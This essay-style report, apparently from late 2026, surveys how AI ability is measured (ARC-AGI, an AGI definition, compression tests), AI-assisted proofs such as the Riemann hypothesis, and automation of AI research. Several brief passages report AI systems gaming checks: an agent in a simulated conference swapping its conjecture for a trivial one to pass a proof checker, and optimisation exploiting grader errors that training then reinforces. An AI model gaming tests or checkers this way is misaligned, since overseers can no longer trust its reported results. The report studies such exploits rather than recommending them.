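For five years, larger pretrained models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, the best contest entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which briefly trains a network on variations of a puzzle's examples before it answers. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 then showed that long written reasoning also worked. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report by ARC Prize, models without such reasoning still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026.

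ARC Prize released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules and take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for the originals. At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) said that "scaling up" would not close the remaining gaps and that new ideas were needed. That May, the paper *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 3% for o3. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

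Part of this rise probably came from practice. A lab can have a model generate and solve new puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. It can repeat this until millions of puzzles cover most of what the test might contain. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning contained phrases such as "Green (3)". Green is the correct colour for 3 in ARC data, but the prompt gave only numbers and never mentioned ARC.

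ARC Prize was right that a larger pretrained model would not be enough. But the new idea it called for, reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, was an extension of current methods rather than a new paradigm. It was already public six months before ARC-AGI-2 came out, and labs mainly had to develop it further.

Much smaller systems have also improved. ARC Prize runs a yearly contest in which entries must work without internet access and within a limited computing budget. The 2025 winner scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the next winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%, and that three other teams also passed 85%. Chen's system used open-source AI, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

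*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that uses no neural network and searches for short rules that reproduce a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles at $0.000035 each, more than 5,000 times cheaper than the 2025 winner. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of solvers, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. A frontier model's high score therefore does not show that its method is efficient, though a cheap puzzle solver, like a chess engine, may be useless for anything else.

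### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the earlier static puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. In one game, the player is in a maze with guards and moving patrols, and has to work out by trial and error what each key does, what the guards do and what counts as winning. The games are turn-based, so reflexes do not matter. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

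The designers also tried to keep AI systems from practicing for the test. They kept 110 of the 135 games private and made them unlike the public ones. They tested whether one program could solve two games while being much shorter than two separate solutions, which would suggest that the games were too similar.

The score depends on how many actions a model takes. If a typical successful human player finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model's score for that level is

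*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third. Very low scores are therefore hard to interpret. A model could average 0.5% by finishing only the first level of every game, in about 3.7 times as many actions as a person, or by finishing almost no levels.

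When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next releases, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores rose quickly after that.

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Before September 2026 | 7.8% | – |
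| Claude Opus 5 | Before September 2026 | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Faisal's account of ARC Prize's December results. Zvi Mowshowitz had reported 79% in November.

### What the adapted setup supplied

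In the standard setup, a model receives the current picture and any notes it chose to write, but loses its private reasoning after every move. The Decoder reports that OpenAI objected to this setup when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and that ARC Prize defended it as a way to compare all providers under the same conditions.

The adapted setup keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it grows too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares this setup with the standard one at six levels of reasoning effort. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup, and at least 96.7% at every level in the adapted one, even with reasoning effort set to "none". Keeping the record of earlier moves and reasoning evidently mattered much more than reasoning longer about each move.

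The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* discounts the 99.9% because of the gap. That is fair when comparing models under identical conditions. But current methods include the software around a model, and this software contains no strategy for the games. It provides only a general-purpose memory that works just as well for programming or research.

Software written for particular games may not help a model with others. In an early test, ARC Prize hired researchers to build such software around three public games and then tried it on others. The software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. People had supplied part of the solution through the software, and that part did not carry over.

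The best adapted run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed, so the model cost about 19 times as much per game as a person who completed it. If the cost of a fixed AI task keeps falling at least fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the two costs would be equal in just over two years.

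At its highest reasoning effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among players who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. Once a model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they began to win. Astra wrote itself notes in an algebraic shorthand. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it run code, and it built its own maze solver and a model of how the patrols moved.

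This result bears on the worry that models learn too slowly, because within a session Astra learned these games from less experience than people needed. However, an action count covers only the experience a system gains during the test. Chollet's formula also counts what the system brings to the test, which for Astra includes everything it learned in training. Because the games are secret, a lab can't practise on them, but it could generate thousands of similar ones. ARC Prize cannot inspect a lab's training data to find out how much such practice contributed to a high score.

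ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but does not claim it is AGI. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. This is a stricter position than in 2025, when ARC Prize wrote that AGI would have arrived once nobody could find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. ARC-AGI-3 no longer contains such tasks, though they may exist elsewhere.

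The speed of the change matters more than the exact score in the dispute about whether new paradigms are needed. ARC Prize's researchers argued in their 2026 technical report that reasoning models can automate only domains that their training covers well and that give exact feedback. Less than six months after the launch, a model handled unfamiliar games without instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which are all current methods. Unless practice on similar games explains most of the gain, models need good training coverage less than ARC Prize's researchers thought. The games don't test whether models need feedback, because every game signals when the player completes a level.

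### A profile of ten human abilities

ARC-AGI covers a small part of what people can do. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to cover the rest by borrowing from the psychology of intelligence testing. They define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together across people. Each of ten abilities is worth 10 points:

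| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain a historical event | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understand a long passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keep track of a list as it changes | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remember a story from an earlier session | 0 | 0 |
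| Long-term memory retrieval | Recall facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Notice what is wrong with a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Keep to a musical beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Compare two items quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled in about two years, but the score for storing new long-term memories stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test the underlying ability rather than workarounds such as stored notes. Of the ten abilities, this one seems least likely to improve with a larger model of the same kind, and researchers are working on several methods that let a model keep learning.

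The scores are now old, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the original figures for its frontier model. Astra's success at inferring the rules of unfamiliar games suggests that at least the reasoning score would be higher today.

The equal weights are hard to defend. A system that cannot hear loses as many points as one that cannot reason, although a deaf person can do nearly any intellectual job. Adding up the points also lets strengths hide a serious weakness. A model with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90%, yet it could never learn a job the way a new employee does. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative that considers how balanced the abilities are. The choice of formula matters a great deal, since multiplying GPT-5's ten scores instead of adding them would give zero.

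The list leaves out six physical and sensory abilities from the underlying theory, such as touch and coordination, because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure the mind rather than the body. The theory also describes how people differ from one another, so an ability that every healthy adult has to about the same degree would hardly show up in its data, even if machines lacked it completely.

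### Compression as a standard

In 2026, Hector Zenil of King's College London and colleagues published a test in *Nature Communications* that was meant to avoid using people as the standard. Zenil explained it in a Nautilus interview, *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026). He objects that ARC-AGI rewards a system for behaving like a human, which need not be the same as being intelligent.

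The test relies on the theory of algorithmic randomness, in which a sequence is random if no program much shorter than the sequence can produce it. The first thousand squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) are not random, because a one-line program can print them. A thousand coin flips are almost certainly random, so the shortest program has to list them. Finding a short program for a sequence makes it possible to predict later terms, as in Solomonoff's theory. Zenil regards science as the same activity on a larger scale, since a law of planetary motion compresses centuries of observations into a line of mathematics.

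Zenil's group gave leading language models, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, problems in abstraction, in working backwards from data to what produced it, and in predicting and generating short sequences. Some newer models did worse than their predecessors. Zenil takes this as evidence that developers tune models to do well on human-centred tests without improving their deeper ability. But he told Nautilus that the success of language models had moved him closer to the view that pattern matching and more data can achieve a lot.

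The test has a firm theoretical basis, but its results are hard to apply to current systems. Any practical version has to approximate the length of the shortest program, and with short sequences the result depends heavily on the programming language. Zenil distinguishes pure language models from systems that combine them with symbolic tools, which he considers necessary for causal understanding. A model that can run code can search for short programs, as Case and Danger's solver does. Models also became far better at mathematics over the same period, so a decline on this test does not mean a decline in the abilities that scientists use.

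Zenil also uses an unusual standard for superintelligence, in which a system must be flawless at abstraction and at predicting whatever is predictable. A system could outperform every research organisation in the world without meeting this standard.

### Measuring ability above the human level

The tests by Hendrycks and colleagues and by ARC Prize compare AI with people, so they stop being informative once a system does as well as a person. Genewein and colleagues know of no finite test of general ability beyond that point.

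A theoretical measure does exist. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both now among Genewein's co-authors, defined the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> · *V*(μ)

where the sum covers every computable environment μ, *V*(μ) is the reward the agent can expect there, and *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment. AIXI is the agent with the highest possible Υ. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, so a practical test has to pick a limited number of tasks, and a developer can then improve the score on those tasks without improving much else.

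Strong optimisation makes this worse because it finds the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly accepts one bad answer in 10,000, a person who submits ten bad answers will almost never benefit, but a system that submits 50,000 independent ones has a 99% chance of getting at least one accepted. Reinforcement learning would then train the system to produce more answers like the accepted one. The proof checker bug that spread through Genewein and colleagues' simulated conference worked this way. ARC Prize anticipated the problem and limits the credit for any level to slightly more than a human player's, so that a model that finds a two-move exploit in a 20-move level cannot inflate its average.

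In some fields, researchers can measure AI ability beyond the human level. Chess programs play one another, so their ratings can rise indefinitely without human opponents. Mathematicians can give an AI an unsolved problem and check its proof by computer. But there is no such contest or checker for running a ministry or choosing a research programme, and experts who cannot produce a better plan themselves may not recognise one. Researchers can combine many tests into a single scale, as Epoch AI does, but the top of that scale depends on the hardest test that models have not yet mastered. Measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can complete has a similar limit, because there are too few sufficiently long tasks.

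Test scores are therefore weak evidence about whether current methods can reach superintelligence. A score near zero does not establish that a new idea is needed, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to above 60% in less than six months. A perfect score shows only that one test can no longer measure improvement. The zero for memory storage is more informative than most low scores because it has a known cause, which is that the weights do not change.

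ARC Prize plans to release its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027. Faisal says it will target the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. The test will be hard to grade because an answer key cannot contain a truly new idea. Open research problems avoid part of that difficulty, because nobody can have memorised the solution and, at least in mathematics, a computer can check it.

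## What AI has discovered in mathematics, science and AI research

In 2026, AI systems began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* dates this to May, when an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, in October it released 706 results at once, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But these results could all be new combinations of existing human ideas, and some researchers doubt that current methods can produce anything else.

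### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier and credit the hypothesis to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. A model trained on human writing receives ready-made concepts, such as force and causality, that people took centuries to extract from raw experience by proposing and testing ideas. If a model can only recombine the concepts it has received, its superhuman results come from speed and memory, and it will not get beyond human concepts.

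Lerchner goes further and argues that computation alone cannot discover a basic concept, because something that experiences the world must first connect physical reality to symbols. If he is right, no new architecture or learning rule would be enough. A weaker claim, that today's training gives a model no way to form concepts from raw data, is easier to test and matters more for the choice between extending current methods and replacing them. Genewein and colleagues suggest that learning by acting in the physical world might remove this limit. Ziming Liu's transformer developed an internal representation of force from planetary positions alone, which counts against the weaker claim in its most general form, although the researchers had to restrict the model's input to get this result.

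Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with their imagined model that has read nothing from Newton's time or later. It would need to discover calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism before it could start on general relativity. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. That would be a much smaller step, and *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) mentions it as a possible experiment.

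By 1911 many of the parts of general relativity were in print. Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Bernhard Riemann's geometry of curved spaces was decades old, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's law. A model might pass Hassabis's test by combining known ideas in a way nobody had tried, whereas the pre-Newtonian model would have to create most of the ideas first. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) similarly distinguishes combining existing building blocks from adding new ones. It cites an argument by Zahavy that language models struggle with leaps like the one from Newton to Einstein.

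### Models that have read nothing modern

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that prompting a current model to forget the last century does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only through cause and effect. For example, a model told to reason like a physicist of 1911 may suggest that space is curved because it has already learned general relativity. Researchers have instead trained models such as TimeCapsuleLLM, GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM from scratch on old text.

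One of the largest is talkie, which Levine and colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It has 13 billion weights, so it follows the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per weight, and its training took about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The team also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and compute on web text. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic. The twin did better on questions about knowledge, but leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

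To see how far such models can go beyond their training text, the researchers asked historical models of several sizes to write programs in Python, a language that appeared in 1991. Each model saw a few example functions in its input and had 100 attempts at each problem. The historical models did far worse than modern ones that had read code, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. They may be right, but a model could also have found a one-character change by luck in 100 attempts.

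Keeping later knowledge out of the training text is hard because an old book may have a modern introduction, and a modern document may have the wrong date. Talkie should contain no information from after 1930, yet it has some about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, by prompting models to recall each event and by measuring how well they predict a description of it. The historical models' predictions got worse from shortly before their cutoff dates onwards, as they should if most of the filtering worked. That is good enough for studying how people wrote in 1913, but it may not be for testing rediscovery, since a single footnote about Einstein could reveal the answer.

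The supply of old text is a bigger obstacle. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens. A trillion would suit a model with 50 billion weights, which would take 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, half as much as Chinchilla took. A cutoff in 1911 would leave less text. Much of the text also contains errors, because software has to read it from scanned pages. In controlled experiments, models trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. More accurate scanning software exists, but it uses modern AI models, which sometimes insert modern facts.

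A historical model therefore cannot come close to a frontier model through pretraining alone. If one failed to find general relativity, that would be little evidence about current methods, because a modern model of that size would also be bad at physics. Success would be strong evidence against the abstraction barrier, provided that no later text had leaked into the training data. Levine and colleagues have not reported an attempt.

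### The Riemann hypothesis

Researchers can give a frontier model problems that nobody has solved, even though they cannot hide a century of physics from it. One such problem is the Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, which states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, has a real part of exactly one half. The zeta function is closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that his colleagues prized the problem because they were fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before. Only a new type of mathematics would clearly break the abstraction barrier.

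Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method counts the solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repetitions, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there are at most 100 solutions. Confirming the repetitions requires derivatives, which whole numbers don't have.

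Alpöge replaced the derivatives with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude suggested, among other contributions, that the chain's length should be the square root of *X*, a quantity in the argument. The work took about six weeks. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese report, dates its start to October 6 and the breakthrough to November 15.

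Alpöge chose the problem, the starting point and the general direction, but he says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He admits he has not mastered some of the mathematics Claude used, and warns that his description of those parts, which he took from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The check confirms only that the proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, not that this statement is the famous problem. In a case study of a simulated conference by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), which Genewein and colleagues describe, one agent exploited this kind of weakness to replace its conjecture with a trivial one. For Alpöge's proof, other people had fixed the statement in advance. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*,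 report writing a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Two comparison tools later confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) also reports the checks by Andrew Sutherland of MIT. All 175,187 files compiled, and the five main theorems, which include the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Other people ran the proof through several independent checkers. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why the variety helps: programmers wrote the checkers in different languages,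 so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

No checker can determine whether the proof contains a new concept. Stepanov's method is more than fifty years old and theta lifts are also an established tool, but using them together on this problem is new. The proof therefore looks more like the second of Tao's two possibilities, and HeadTopics likewise describes the breakthrough as a combination of existing methods. But nobody has yet understood the whole argument, and Understanding AI describes it as too long, broad and rough for anyone to say what new ideas it contains.

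That may change soon. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length, so most of that length evidently wasn't mathematical substance. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has also published a draft explanation. Another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, has written a 900-page draft proof without AI, but it still has gaps. If he can close them, mathematicians will be able to compare what a person and a model each had to invent.

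### Exotic spheres and linear programs

On December 4, 2026, OpenAI released six papers in which an internal model disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two shapes can match continuously, meaning that one can be stretched into the other without tearing, but not smoothly, because every such stretching leaves a crease somewhere. The conjecture said this could not happen with the four-dimensional sphere. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the papers construct "exotic" spheres that violate the conjecture, and the main result is a Lean proof.

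People supplied both the question and the central concept. John Milnor discovered exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956, and topologists had long had candidates in four dimensions but could not prove that any was exotic. The model found an example of this known kind of object and proved that it was one. The proof may also contain a new way to tell such spheres apart, which would be a more interesting discovery for the abstraction barrier, but topologists have only begun to read the papers.

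Ten days earlier, OpenAI had released AI solutions to two problems. The researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them the two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). The first concerns linear programming, which finds the best value of some quantity under a set of limits, such as the cheapest diet that contains enough of every nutrient. Efficient algorithms have existed since 1979, but they take more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the data have more digits. For a strongly polynomial algorithm, the limit on the number of steps depends only on the number of variables and limits in the problem. Stephen Smale listed finding such an algorithm among his problems for the next century in 1998, and OpenAI's AI has now found one.

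The second solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and it passed Lean's checker. The permitted solutions of a linear program form a many-sided shape, with a best solution at one of its corners. The classic simplex method walks along the edges from corner to corner, and the conjecture held that a reasonably short path always exists. Because the conjecture is false, a walk from an arbitrary corner must sometimes take too many steps, however the method chooses its edges. The new algorithm therefore can't just be the simplex method with a better rule for choosing edges, which many researchers had hoped to find, but it could still consist of familiar parts. Here too, people had precisely defined the problem and what would count as an answer.

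### How to recognise a new concept

*Beyond Fixed Representations* offers a useful standard for judging abstractions, which turn recurring structures into reusable parts. A good abstraction shortens the description of a family of cases. For example, a concept that takes 1,000 lines to define and saves 50 lines per use breaks even after 20 uses. A single proof, even of a famous theorem, cannot show that a concept meets this standard. Better evidence would be a definition that a model introduced for one problem and that mathematicians or other models then used in many others. OpenAI's 706 results from October would be a good place to look for such a definition.

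By this standard, combining ideas and creating them also differ in degree. Newton's calculus drew on existing work on tangents, areas and infinite series, and it became a new concept because it replaced a collection of separate tricks. Alpöge's earlier work on fluids with Tristan Buckmaster extended a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to the blog Computational Complexity, and most good mathematics builds on earlier work in this way. If recombining existing ideas can prove the Riemann hypothesis, an AI that can only recombine ideas could still do a great deal of science.

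People posed all of these problems, though, and the human share can otherwise be very small. Nautilus reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem of Paul Erdős, and that the main idea came from the model. Results are harder to judge without a precise question. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published a new approach to quantum gravity after working through about 400 million tokens with GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports mixed reactions. Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems the AI had introduced, and Peter Woit called the work a "publicity stunt". *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026) reports that in the same field and month, Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems that people had already stated, and that Lean checked one of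 the solutions.

John Sous, a physicist at Yale, sees the same division. He and his colleagues went through 250 answers that AI models had supposedly got wrong on physics tests and found only 12 physics errors. The rest came from faulty questions and faulty grading. Sous says in The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* that he expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. But he thinks interesting physics starts when someone meets something confusing and builds a model to explain it. He does not yet know whether AI can take research from there to a result.

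### When experiments set the pace

A new concept in physics or chemistry also has to match how the world behaves, and testing that takes as long as the experiment does. Genewein and colleagues call this the embodied bottleneck. A model can propose a reaction in seconds, but more computing power doesn't make the chemicals react faster.

Google DeepMind and the Polish company Molecule.one ran into this limit when they used AI to develop a new way of making organic compounds. They combined the model Gemini 4 Argon with Maria, a system that controls Molecule.one's robotic laboratory, and let the AI choose the research direction. It proposed forming bonds between carbon atoms by removing a nitrogen atom from the molecule, and combining in one vessel several steps that chemists usually perform separately. The business outlet Inc. Russia reports that the system planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes.

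Most of the first reactions failed. Chemists found that some starting materials were incompatible and helped the system change the conditions. The laboratory eventually made 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. The method can use a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as a specialised alternative. The project took 31 days. Planning the 384 experiments took less than a thousandth of that time, so even instant planning would hardly have shortened the project. Avoiding the incompatible materials from the start might have saved days.

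Automation can still remove much of the waiting between experiments. At Yale, Logan Wright's group lets Claude collect data and control the shape of laser pulses that hit rubidium atoms. The model can do in one night what would take a person a week. Unlike clinical trials, these experiments are short, and a machine controls every input and reads every output, which makes them easier to automate.

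### How much of AI research AI now does

AI research falls between mathematics and chemistry in how easily ideas can be tested. Its experiments run entirely on computers, but the large ones can take weeks and thousands of chips. If AI can do this research well, it might find whatever current methods lack without people having to think of it themselves.

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways AI systems can help improve their successors. They can write better code and designs for training methods, architectures and chips. They can produce data, such as proofs and worked solutions, for the next model to learn from. Groups of them can also divide up work, which frees resources for more work. All three already happen to some extent. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, has found faster ways to multiply matrices and better circuits for chips. Only better designs could replace the transformer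 or gradient descent, since the other two build on the existing system.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models. If people had to do the other 74% exactly as before, Claude's share could raise output by at most a factor of 1/0.74, or 1.35, but Claude also speeds up the work that people lead. According to Infobae's October 2026 report on a securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September.

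With access to internal data, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It concluded that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Outsiders cannot follow all of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

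The finding shows that AI research assistance already matters, but not what kind of research the models are doing, since a lab could double its pace by tuning existing methods faster. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) gives a clearer example of the research itself. AI agents at Anthropic tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They succeeded on all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Because the agents could measure each of these well-characterised failures, they could try many methods and keep the one that scored best.

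### Whether self-improvement can sustain itself

If better AI speeds up AI research, which then produces better AI, progress might accelerate without limit. Genewein and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement. Whether it runs away depends on two opposing effects, which a simple model can show. Let *A* be the research ability of AI systems, and suppose that all other resources stay fixed:

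growth rate of *A* = *k* · *A*<sup>*a* − *d*</sup>

Here *k* sets the initial speed, *a* measures how strongly better AI speeds up research, and *d* measures how quickly research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. If *a* equals *d*, the growth rate stays constant and *A* grows exponentially. The growth rate falls over time if *a* is smaller than *d* and rises if it is larger. With *k* = 1 per year, *a* − *d* = 1 and a starting value of 1, ability doubles in six months, reaches ten times its starting value after about eleven months, and becomes infinite after a year. No real system can reach infinite ability, and Genewein and colleagues expect shortages of some kind to slow growth long before then.

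Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the loop is much too weak to run away. He estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, which in the simple model roughly means that *a* is only a tenth to a fifth of *d*. AI would keep improving quickly because companies keep adding money and chips, not because the improvement feeds itself. He notes that each step of progress has needed exponentially more resources, and he saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the data available in September 2026. He also says that better data are needed and that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

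METR's assessment, published six weeks later, describes the kind of acceleration that Naam had not found, but it does not refute him. A lab's pace may rise once and then level off when it goes from using AI for hardly any of its research to using it for a quarter. For a self-sustaining loop, each new generation of models would need to raise the pace again without additional chips. OpenAI attributes its own recent acceleration less to automated research than to long-term research and investment in compute, which fits Naam's view fairly well.

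The best evidence that research gets harder comes from computer chips. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that this matters much less if the researchers are programs. Training that many more people takes decades, but a company could run 18 times as many copies of an artificial researcher within hours by reassigning chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, then after about 15 months the larger group would cost no more than the original group does today.

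This is a good answer to the claim that rising difficulty will soon stop progress, but a weaker one to Naam's argument. Part of the tenfold growth comes from higher spending, and a self-sustaining loop would have to work without that outside help. Both sides could be right if progress is rapid while compute keeps growing but there is no explosion once that growth stops.

Experiments also use chips. If a lab runs 18 times as many artificial researchers on the same hardware, each has at most an eighteenth as much computing power for experiments, and running the researchers uses some of that. Genewein and colleagues accept that even digital researchers must wait for increasingly large experiments. They hope more capable systems will form better hypotheses and so need fewer experiments, which depends on judgement about what is worth trying.

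### Choosing what to try

Baig, Joren and Benton tested that judgement in *TASTE* (August 2026). They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, random guessing would score at least as high as the best model about 4% of the time. In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* repeated the test with newer models. Two of them scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

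The newer models are far better at mathematics and programming than older ones, but their ability to judge research proposals has not improved along with these skills. The evidence is limited because the test measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which ideas will work, and covers one young field in which few proposals have a clear outcome. But Epoch AI also found in November that models working on research tasks tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

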